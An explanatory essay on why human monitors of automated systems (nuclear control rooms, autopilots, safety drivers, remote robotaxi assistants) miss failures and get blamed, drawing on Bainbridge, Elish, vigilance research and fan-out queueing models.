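# The human in the loop problem: why people who monitor automated systems fail, and why they are blamed

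## What is the human in the loop problem?

The human in the loop problem arises when a machine does the work and a person is responsible for catching its failures. That person often gets blamed for the failures they don't catch. A human in the loop is anyone in an automated process who can approve, correct or stop what the machine does. A monitor is a human in the loop whose job is to watch automated systems and act when they fail or signal that they need intervention.

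The control room crew at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had this job on March 28, 1979. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) recounts that at 4 am, five hours into the crew's eight-hour night shift, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe in the basement accidentally cut off a flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. As designed, the reactor shut down and emergency systems started automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. The *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), from the inquiry known as the Kemeny Commission, describes what the crew could see. A light on the panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the crew took this to mean that it had closed. Over 100 alarms went off,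 and the crew had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. Fearing that the system was filling up with water, the operators cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours, and over a third of the core melted.

The problem has four parts. The task is passive, so the monitor spends most of a shift just watching. Failures are rare, so the monitor seldom practises the response and has little reason to expect a failure on any given shift. When one happens, the monitor lacks the information to understand it or the authority to deal with it. (One Three Mile Island operator had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility changed nothing.) The monitor is nevertheless fully responsible for the outcome. Plenty of reasonable jobs have one or two of these features.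 A lifeguard spends hours waiting for a rare emergency, but can see the whole pool and may jump in without asking anyone. A monitor whose job has all four may be set up to fail, meaning that people given that duty under those conditions will fail at a known rate. Researchers can test this claim about people in general, but it does not by itself excuse any particular monitor.

### The jobs

Several jobs fit this description, and what a person can fairly be held responsible for depends a good deal on which job they have. A safety driver sits in a self-driving vehicle during testing and must take over if it makes a mistake. The driver can reach the controls but may have only seconds to use them. The woman at the wheel of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was a safety driver.

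In remote assistance, a person sends advice or answers to a vehicle or robot from afar while its software keeps control. If a car stops behind a parked lorry, the assistant can confirm that it may go round, but the software steers. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes directly. The remote driver's duty is close to an ordinary driver's, except that the remote driver sees the road only through a data link.

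A reviewer approves or rejects a machine's decisions and may never operate physical equipment. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* starts from such an arrangement, in which AI agents do office work and a human operator is supposed to watch them and step in if something goes wrong.

All of these jobs involve a handoff, when a machine passes control or a decision to a person. According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme decided that it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem for a car that drives itself in all but the hardest situations, and changed its focus.

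### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why handoffs go badly is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, published in 1983, before any of these vehicles existed. Bainbridge was then a psychologist at University College London. The five-page paper is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She begins with designers, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of problems once the plant is running. They also leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator may have little support in doing them. They include monitoring the automatic system and, when it does not work properly, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

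Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. A former expert who has since only monitored may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people recall best what they use often. The monitor also lacks a current picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a monitor who must act at once can't do this. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the monitor needs more skill than normal operation would demand. The first automated plants relied on monitors who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that their successors would never have had that skill.

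Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

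Bainbridge's most serious objection, which would apply even to a monitor who never got tired, is that the monitor's task is impossible. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster than a person can, and to more variables, so nobody can check each step as it runs. The monitor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should now decide which results to accept.

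This objection seems right for a chemical batch whose variables must follow a set path over time. It seems less right for a car, because a person who could not have written the software can still see that the car is heading for a wall. The objection is strongest where a wrong decision looks much like a right one.

Bainbridge described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible", and said it gives operators no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She reported no experiment of her own. She argued from other people's studies and knowledge of real plants,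 and gave no figures for how often monitors miss failures.

### The moral crumple zone

Bainbridge wrote about why the monitor fails, and Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, wrote about what happens to the monitor afterwards. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control over an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. This protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". After studying decades of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots with her colleague Tim Hwang, she had already argued in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) that control had moved to the automation while responsibility had stayed with the pilot.

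Elish's idea goes beyond scapegoating, because nobody has to intend it. Designers, managers and regulators all shape what an operator can do, but the operator is the one present, and news coverage tends to start with them. She does not think this always happens. The Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also had no sign of a malfunction other than patients' reports of pain. Elish examines how people perceive blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability.

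Three Mile Island is the first of her two main cases. She concedes that the operators' actions "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse. A maintenance worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and the control room crew then overrode the last safety system. The Kemeny Commission found that if the crew had left the emergency injection alone, it would have prevented damage to the core even with the relief valve stuck open. But the design left the crew without information they needed. No indicator in the control room showed the wrongly closed valves. The crew had to infer one critical water level from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The misleading valve light had been added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the Kemeny Commission. Within two weeks of the meltdown,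 the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

The best evidence that the crew's mistake was predictable is an earlier event at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators also interfered with the emergency injection, apparently misled by the same rising water level. Carelessness is a weak explanation when two crews make the same error from the same reading. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the event could quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility raised related concerns, but nobody told the plants what operators should do in such an event.

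Elish's second case is harder, because the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had enough information to save the aircraft. On June 1, 2009, during the flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls changed from Normal Law, in which the computers override any input that would stall the aircraft, to Alternate Law, which has no such protection. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up. Lowering the nose to recover from a stall is basic flying knowledge, and Elish grants that the pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to do it. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft's design also made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back,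 and neither knew. Once the nose was far too high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. All 228 people on board died. Both copilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly, which is almost exactly the situation Bainbridge described for later generations.

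Elish adds that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handoff then fails, only the pilot can be at fault.

French courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the companies. In April 2023, a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus because it found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this on May 21, 2026. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the causal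 chain within which the pilots acted. Part of that chain was problems with this type of pitot tube, which Airbus had known about since at least 2002, according to an Associated Press investigation described in LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. The conviction is not final, because Airbus (2026) has announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation. Airbus also noted that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

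The judge's reasoning is close to Elish's, but the word "solely" goes further than she does. If the pilots, the airline and the manufacturer shared control, then placing all the responsibility on the companies is a simplification, as is placing it all on the pilots.

### Why organisations keep a person there

One good reason to keep people in the loop, despite this record, is that they do catch failures. At Davis-Besse, the crew closed off the stuck valve after about 20 minutes and the incident had no serious consequences, though it helped that the reactor was at only 9 per cent power. Designers cannot plan for every event, and Bainbridge concluded that people who are not short of time can be impressive problem solvers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset without which training, procedures and automation would not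 work. Elish's cases cannot settle how large this benefit is, because both are accidents, and commissions of inquiry rarely examine problems that an operator noticed and fixed. She also points out that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer, but those aircraft had pilots, so their safety record reflects pilots and automation together.

Other reasons for keeping a person in the loop have less to do with catching failures. Full automation may cost more than the product is worth. Bainbridge also thought the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Sometimes the law requires a person in charge. In the United States, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. The regulation's wording has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying,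 and the courts have consistently upheld the regulation.

Finally, somebody has to answer for failures. Elish accepts this, because a machine cannot be accountable to society in the way that a person can. But she objects that designers and managers are people too, and that "human error" usually means the operator's error, not theirs. She borrows the phrase "liability sponge" for an operator who takes on the liability that the others don't. Such an operator needs only to be present, whereas one who is there for safety needs good instruments and regular practice. It can be hard to tell from outside which kind an organisation has hired. Elish gives the example of a feature that Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the car would choose when to change lanes and the driver would approve the change by clicking the turn signal. The click might prompt the driver to look in the mirror, but it would also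 make the driver the person who approved the manoeuvre.

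## Why do people miss the failures of machines that usually work?

Systematic research on monitoring began during the Second World War, when British aircrew over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies research review, says these observers were well trained and obviously motivated, yet missed more and more blips as their watch went on. According to Noyes, radar operators worked eight-hour shifts at a time when researchers knew very little about how long anyone could sustain this kind of attention. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem at the Royal Air Force's request. Time on watch was only one of several reasons why people miss signals.

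### Attention falls within half an hour

Mackworth simulated the radar display with the Clock Test and published the results in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, covering the same distance every second except when it skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. After the first 30 minutes, people missed more skips, and their performance stayed low until the end. A break after the first half hour restored it completely.

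This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have found it. The National Academies put the fall in Mackworth's study at about 10 per cent after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later work the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A monitor who worked a long shift without breaks would therefore spend nearly all of it at the lower level, so that level probably matters more than the decline.

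People miss more signals when the signals are faint or brief, when they can't predict when or where one will appear, and when they have to check a fast stream of ordinary events for the one that matters. A self-driving car's mistakes are like this, since they come without warning in ordinary traffic. People who start out with frequent signals also detect more later than people who start out with rare ones, whatever rate they then face, so a monitor whose machine has hardly ever failed is at a disadvantage.

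A monitor who fails to report a signal may have been unable to distinguish it, or may have half seen it and wanted more evidence before speaking up. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct reports. If both fall together, the observer has probably become more cautious. The National Academies' review concludes that the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, often reflects this caution, perhaps because participants learn how rare the signals are. Participants become less able to distinguish signals mainly in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are hard to make out or events come quickly. For a safety driver, extra caution would mean waiting a little longer before braking.

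### Rare failures are easier to miss

People who screen X-ray images also miss rare targets, even though a lapse of a few seconds should not make them miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening from the older vigilance experiments because an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, whereas a radar blip disappears and anyone who looks away may never see it.

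People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task in which participants looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the proportion of targets missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Rarity can matter even among targets that are all uncommon. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92 per cent for targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological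 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

A more reliable machine can still lead to fewer missed failures, even if people miss a larger share of them. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and people became four times as likely to miss each one, so total misses would fall by a factor of about 12, not the 50 expected if people had stayed as alert as before.

Some of the caution that people show when targets are rare is reasonable. Suppose that one image in 100 contains a target, and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. A monitor should then report a target only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely with a target present as without one. If half the images contain a target, any evidence in favour is enough. For most monitors, though, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, any evidence in favour is enough even when only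 one image in 100 contains a target. So a monitor who guards against deaths should make many needless stops, and an employer who penalises those stops encourages misses.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who seldom see a target get into the habit of answering "no" too quickly, and that they catch many of their own errors if allowed to correct them. Later experiments, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forced people to respond more slowly but did not improve detection, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to moments when people's minds wandered. They tracked mind wandering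 in 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of images. The cause of a miss affects what a monitor could do about it, although a safety driver can't go back to correct a hasty response the way a screener can recheck the last bag.

Experience and responsibility do not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. *Individual differences* gives miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, compared with 40 per cent or more for untrained people in laboratories. Those are the worst rates rather than typical ones, and rarity may not account for all of them. In *Target-rate effect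 in continuous visual search*, participants watched continuously, which is closer to what a monitor does. They missed the rarer of two targets more often and took longer to respond when they did find it.

### People check a steady machine less

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any the software missed. For some participants, the software detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others its detection rate switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the consistent software were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the people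 with the variable software.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail an earlier version of the experiment, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, of which the software caught 14 when its reliability was high and nine when it was low. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that one of four pointers had moved off centre. After the fourth block, participants with changeable software were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those with steady software. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the group that had used steady software improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

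When the software's reliability stayed constant, people monitoring it did about equally badly whether it caught 14 of 16 malfunctions or only nine. This counts against the natural explanation that people stop checking a machine that has earned their trust, since software that misses seven malfunctions in 16 has not earned much. The researchers suggest that people judge a machine early and don't revise the judgement while it behaves consistently. But the groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a real difference between good and bad software, so I would not treat the point as settled.

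Researchers call this reduced checking automation complacency, an unfortunate name because it suggests a fault of character. The coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents even defined complacency as a kind of "self-satisfaction". The participants seem to have checked less for a more ordinary reason, since people with two other tasks naturally neglect the one that software is handling. The researchers told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because software was handling the gauges, but also told them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

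The 1993 study supports this reading. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This is the best laboratory evidence that a monitor with one job can do it. It also counts against a monitor who takes up a private distraction, since that recreates the divided attention that made people do badly in the experiment. But the sessions lasted half an hour, and in the 1992 version even the good software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, which gave people frequent reminders that it could fail. Someone whose machine fails once a year doesn't get those reminders.

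### Taking over from a machine takes time

After noticing a failure, someone monitoring a machine still has to know what is going on. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means seeing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it by giving people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, did part of the work. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who watch decisions being made don't take in the situation as well as people who make them.

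Participants in that study had no second task. So loss of situation awareness doesn't depend on divided attention the way complacency apparently does, and someone who watches the machine constantly may still be slow to take over.

In a handoff, the person has to notice the alert or the error, look in the right place, work out what is happening, choose an action and carry it out. Each step adds delay, and a car at 40 miles an hour covers about 18 metres every second. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* adds that people who receive a handoff tend to be inattentive, out of practice and too ready to trust the machine. Bainbridge had earlier made much the same argument about industrial plants.

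But handing over control does not always do measurable harm. In another 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, automated one of the tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back. The participants did the task about as well as before. Each group had only six people, but the result is plausible because ten minutes is too short to forget a skill and the changes came on a regular schedule. An unexpected failure after a long quiet period is a much harder test.

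### More automation makes recovery worse

Experiments on this question have had conflicting results, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked automation by how much of the work it takes over. In a hospital, for instance, software might alert staff to abnormal symptoms, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or operate the pump that delivers it. The researchers then correlated the degree of automation with people's performance in each experiment, using Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1.

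More automation went with better routine performance (average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across 11). The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. It gives some statistical support to Bainbridge's claim that the best automation leaves people with the hardest job. However, these results don't show how large the harm is. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers had to work from whether differences were statistically significant, and a tau of −0.34 can't be converted into seconds of delay or a number of missed failures.

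The researchers also looked at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In these, the average for routine performance was +0.68 and the average for recovery was −0.90. They suggest that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the actions themselves, just as people remember words better when they have come up with them. This is a sensible hypothesis, but −0.90 is a weaker result than it looks. Going by the figures for individual experiments, it can only be the average of two of them, both run by the same three people. Two of those people were also among the meta-analysis's four authors.

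### Supervised driving and remote operation

Evidence about partly automated cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine studies with conflicting results. In some, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while in others their workload was about the same as in ordinary driving. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but the findings on this were also mixed.

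The laboratory pattern appears in at least one simulator experiment, in which people supervised a partly automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards it might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when they had more places to check or events came faster.

A remote operator starts with less information than a person in the vehicle. When a stopped car requests help, the operator has to understand the street through the car's cameras and sensors, often after looking at something else. In most current systems, operators wait for such requests, according to NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), which describes work by the psychologist Jing Feng and colleagues. Feng's team proposes giving operators more information and having them follow the vehicles more closely so that they can anticipate trouble. The team has not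 yet tested this.

Under the proposal, an operator who waits for requests does not have to keep watch, but begins each handoff with almost no situation awareness. Following the vehicle closely improves situation awareness, but the operator then has to keep paying attention while almost nothing happens, which Feng says is boring. Following several vehicles creates further problems.

It is easy to underestimate how rarely anything happens while monitoring an automated system. In 2019 Waymo's test cars handed control to a human once every 13,182 miles, according to Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021). If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, which is my assumption, that is about once every 530 hours, whereas the clock test had a skip every 100 seconds. Many of the handoffs would have involved no danger, so dangerous failures would have been rarer still.

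### Does boredom or effort cause the lapses?

Watching for rare events is boring, and many people assume that monitors miss failures because they have too little to do. One of Mackworth's experiments supports this. He told some participants to expect instructions by telephone during a two-hour watch. After an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder, and Shalev reports that their detection improved sharply. If an hour of watching had exhausted their capacity for attention, a phone call could hardly have restored it. Mind wandering, which Dewis and colleagues blame for most missed rare targets, also seems more like a sign of boredom than of strain.

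The other explanation is that watching is hard work and exhausts people's attention. Participants in the 40-minute simulator drive reported a high workload and stress, which people with too little to do don't usually report. The National Academies cite experiments in which the decline got steeper as ordinary events came faster, even when the researchers kept the proportion of signals the same. People also did worse when events came at irregular times, probably because they could no longer rest between them. If boredom were the main problem, a faster and less predictable display should have helped.

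I think both explanations are partly right, and that how much each matters depends on the job. Monitoring a process plant that runs smoothly for hours is mostly boring. A safety driver in a city has to watch a lot but is allowed to do very little, so the job can be both boring and tiring.

The answer affects how responsible monitors are for their lapses. If people lapse because they are bored, it is fairer to say that they could have tried harder, and the telephone message shows that trying harder can work for a while. But Mackworth's participants didn't try harder until somebody called, and the session ended an hour later. Waiting for the call also lowered their performance overall. In another condition, Mackworth told participants to be on high alert and expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone. This had no effect. So I would not put much faith in a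 policy that only tells monitors how important their job is.

### Do laboratory results hold at work?

There are good reasons to doubt that laboratory findings about declining attention apply directly to real monitoring work. Laboratory tasks are usually simple, and the National Academies describe experiments with complex displays in which people showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. Practice can also help. In one study, people who had practiced a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, performed steadily for the whole session. Researchers who studied simulated air traffic control did not find the lower alertness and poorer detection they had expected when people worked with a computer aid rather than without one.

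Another problem is that students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, and only three experiments used experts. The pattern did not seem to depend on expertise, but three experiments are too few to rule out that it does. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, and they doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system.

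This seems right about the numbers, since nobody can use the 10 per cent fall in the clock test to predict what a safety driver will miss. I am more confident about the direction, because people noticed the vigilance decrement on the job before Mackworth studied it in a laboratory. He began his experiments because trained radar observers were missing submarines. Radiologists and security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

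Laboratory results may also make monitoring look easier than it is. Participants are usually rested, sessions usually end within a couple of hours, and signals have to come often enough for researchers to measure anything. Someone monitoring a real system may be on their fourth night shift in a row and may never have seen the failure they are supposed to catch.

### A thousand monitors

A modest rate of inattention can lead to many missed failures across a large workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that each monitor faces one dangerous failure in every 2,000 hours of watching, or about one working year. Suppose also that monitors are inattentive 10 per cent of the time, and that they miss all the failures that happen then but no others. A company with 1,000 monitors would face 1,000 dangerous failures a year, and its monitors would miss about 100.

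The company can predict that total quite well, but not who will miss. If each monitor meets exactly one failure a year and lapses happen independently, there will be between about 80 and 120 misses in most years. Each monitor has a 90 per cent chance of getting through one year without a miss, and about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten. Most people who stay in the job for a decade will therefore miss at least one dangerous failure, even if they are never less attentive than their colleagues.

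Ten per cent of a working year is 200 hours. All 1,000 monitors are inattentive for that long, but only 100 of them have a machine fail dangerously during those hours. Judging monitors by what happened makes those 100 look negligent, although they did the job no differently from the other 900 and, on that basis, deserve the same judgement.

Improving the machine helps less if people also pay less attention. If dangerous failures become half as common but inattention rises from 10 to 15 per cent, monitors miss 75 a year, instead of the 50 they would miss if their attention stayed the same. If inattention doubles to 20 per cent, they miss 100, as many as before the improvement. I made these figures up, and nobody knows how much attention falls as real machines improve, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that we shouldn't assume it stays the same.

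The example assumes that every monitor is equally attentive, but real monitors aren't. Suppose instead that 900 of the monitors are inattentive 5 per cent of the time and the other 100, who watch videos at work, are inattentive 55 per cent of the time. The total is still 100 misses a year, but the video watchers account for 55 of them. A monitor in this workforce who misses a failure is more likely than not to have been careless, even though the company could have predicted the total just as well. To find out which kind of workforce a company has, an investigator would need to know what its monitors do when nothing is going wrong.

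## How many machines can one person watch?

Someone who spends most of a shift waiting seems able to look after more machines, and companies have a reason to assign more, because this spreads one person's wages over more of them. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo (2026). Whether 43 is too many depends on how often the cars need help, whether they need it at the same time, and whether anyone has to watch them in between.

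### Fan-out

The usual starting point is a formula from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) for fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

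Each robot goes through a cycle in which it works alone for the neglect time and then occupies the operator for the interaction time. It therefore uses up a share of the operator's day equal to the interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. The operator has only one day to divide up, so the number of robots that fit into it is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

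Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is ten. Doubling its neglect time, the time it can run alone, raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the time it takes to help. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so one person can drive only one at a time.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the formula on simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. They gave each participant 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. With the same controls, participants kept 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 5.11 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles, and 9.09 when the maze also had fewer obstacles. When the researchers tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the average fell to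 0.89, so participants couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. Some of the first participants, who received a flat payment, hardly tried, and the average rose a good deal once the researchers turned the sessions into races with cash prizes.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, although it grows as the operator gets more robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. They think understanding a new situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. An operator who switches to a robot's camera sees what is in front of it, but has to remember or look up what is behind it. If this adds 30 seconds to each interaction with the delivery robot, its fan-out falls from ten to seven.

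Software can choose which robot the operator should look at next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has picked up the most movement. In a windstorm, that system would show the guard moving trees. The operator may also take longer to understand a situation if they don't know why the software picked it.

Another problem is that fan-out is an average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be while helping ten robots learn to handle objects. The robot working with a test tube needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten such robots would occupy the person for about 31 per cent of the time. The paper warns that such averages do not limit how many robots might call for help at once or how long they might wait.

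Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, measured how long drones waited for help from the person supervising them. Twelve people, most of them with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Once a participant had turned to a drone that needed help, it waited 81.5 seconds on average for a solution. A drone queued behind another waited 35 seconds. The longest waits, 263.7 seconds on average, came when a drone needed help and the participant didn't realise it. For example, a participant might forget to fire at a target and leave the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area.

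These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was not busy with anything else. One group had software that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. In the harder sessions, its members spent so long improving the future schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing.

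Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the delivery robot waits a minute for attention in each cycle, its fan-out falls from ten to 5.5. In the harder sessions, including the waits reduced the estimated number of drones per person by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest reduction was with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not reliable. The researchers also measured the waits with four drones, and adding more would change them. They present the formula as an upper limit, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to choose a safe number.

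Designers still use the simpler formula for planning. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality system for controlling drones, estimates that each drone needs attention about every 263 seconds and that taking manual control occupies the pilot for about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. Some interactions are shorter, and the researchers tested fleets of five, ten and 15. The 38 seconds include five for understanding the situation, which may be enough for a pilot responding to a warning, but the estimate makes no allowance for problems the pilot doesn't notice.

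### A queue with invented numbers

Nobody outside the companies can work out how long a robotaxi waits for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that the office asked seven American self-driving companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all refused to answer. The rates in this example are therefore invented, and only the number of cars per agent comes from Waymo.

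Suppose one agent serves 43 cars, each car asks for help once an hour on average, and an answer takes one minute on average. The fan-out is 60, so serving 43 cars seems manageable. If the requests came at even intervals, one would arrive every 84 seconds, and if each took exactly a minute to answer, no car would ever wait.

Real requests bunch together, and some take longer than others. If both the gaps between requests and the time taken to answer them vary at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives the average wait. The agent can answer 60 requests an hour and receives 43, so the agent is busy 43/60 of the time, or about 72 per cent. The average wait before the agent starts on a request is that share divided by the spare capacity:

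average wait = 0.72 / (60 − 43) hours ≈ 2.5 minutes

About one request in six waits more than five minutes, and one in 24 waits more than ten, even though the agent has nothing to do for 17 minutes in every hour. That idle time may not mean the agent can take on more cars. The agent is busy about 72 per cent of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance got significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, so this agent may already have too many.

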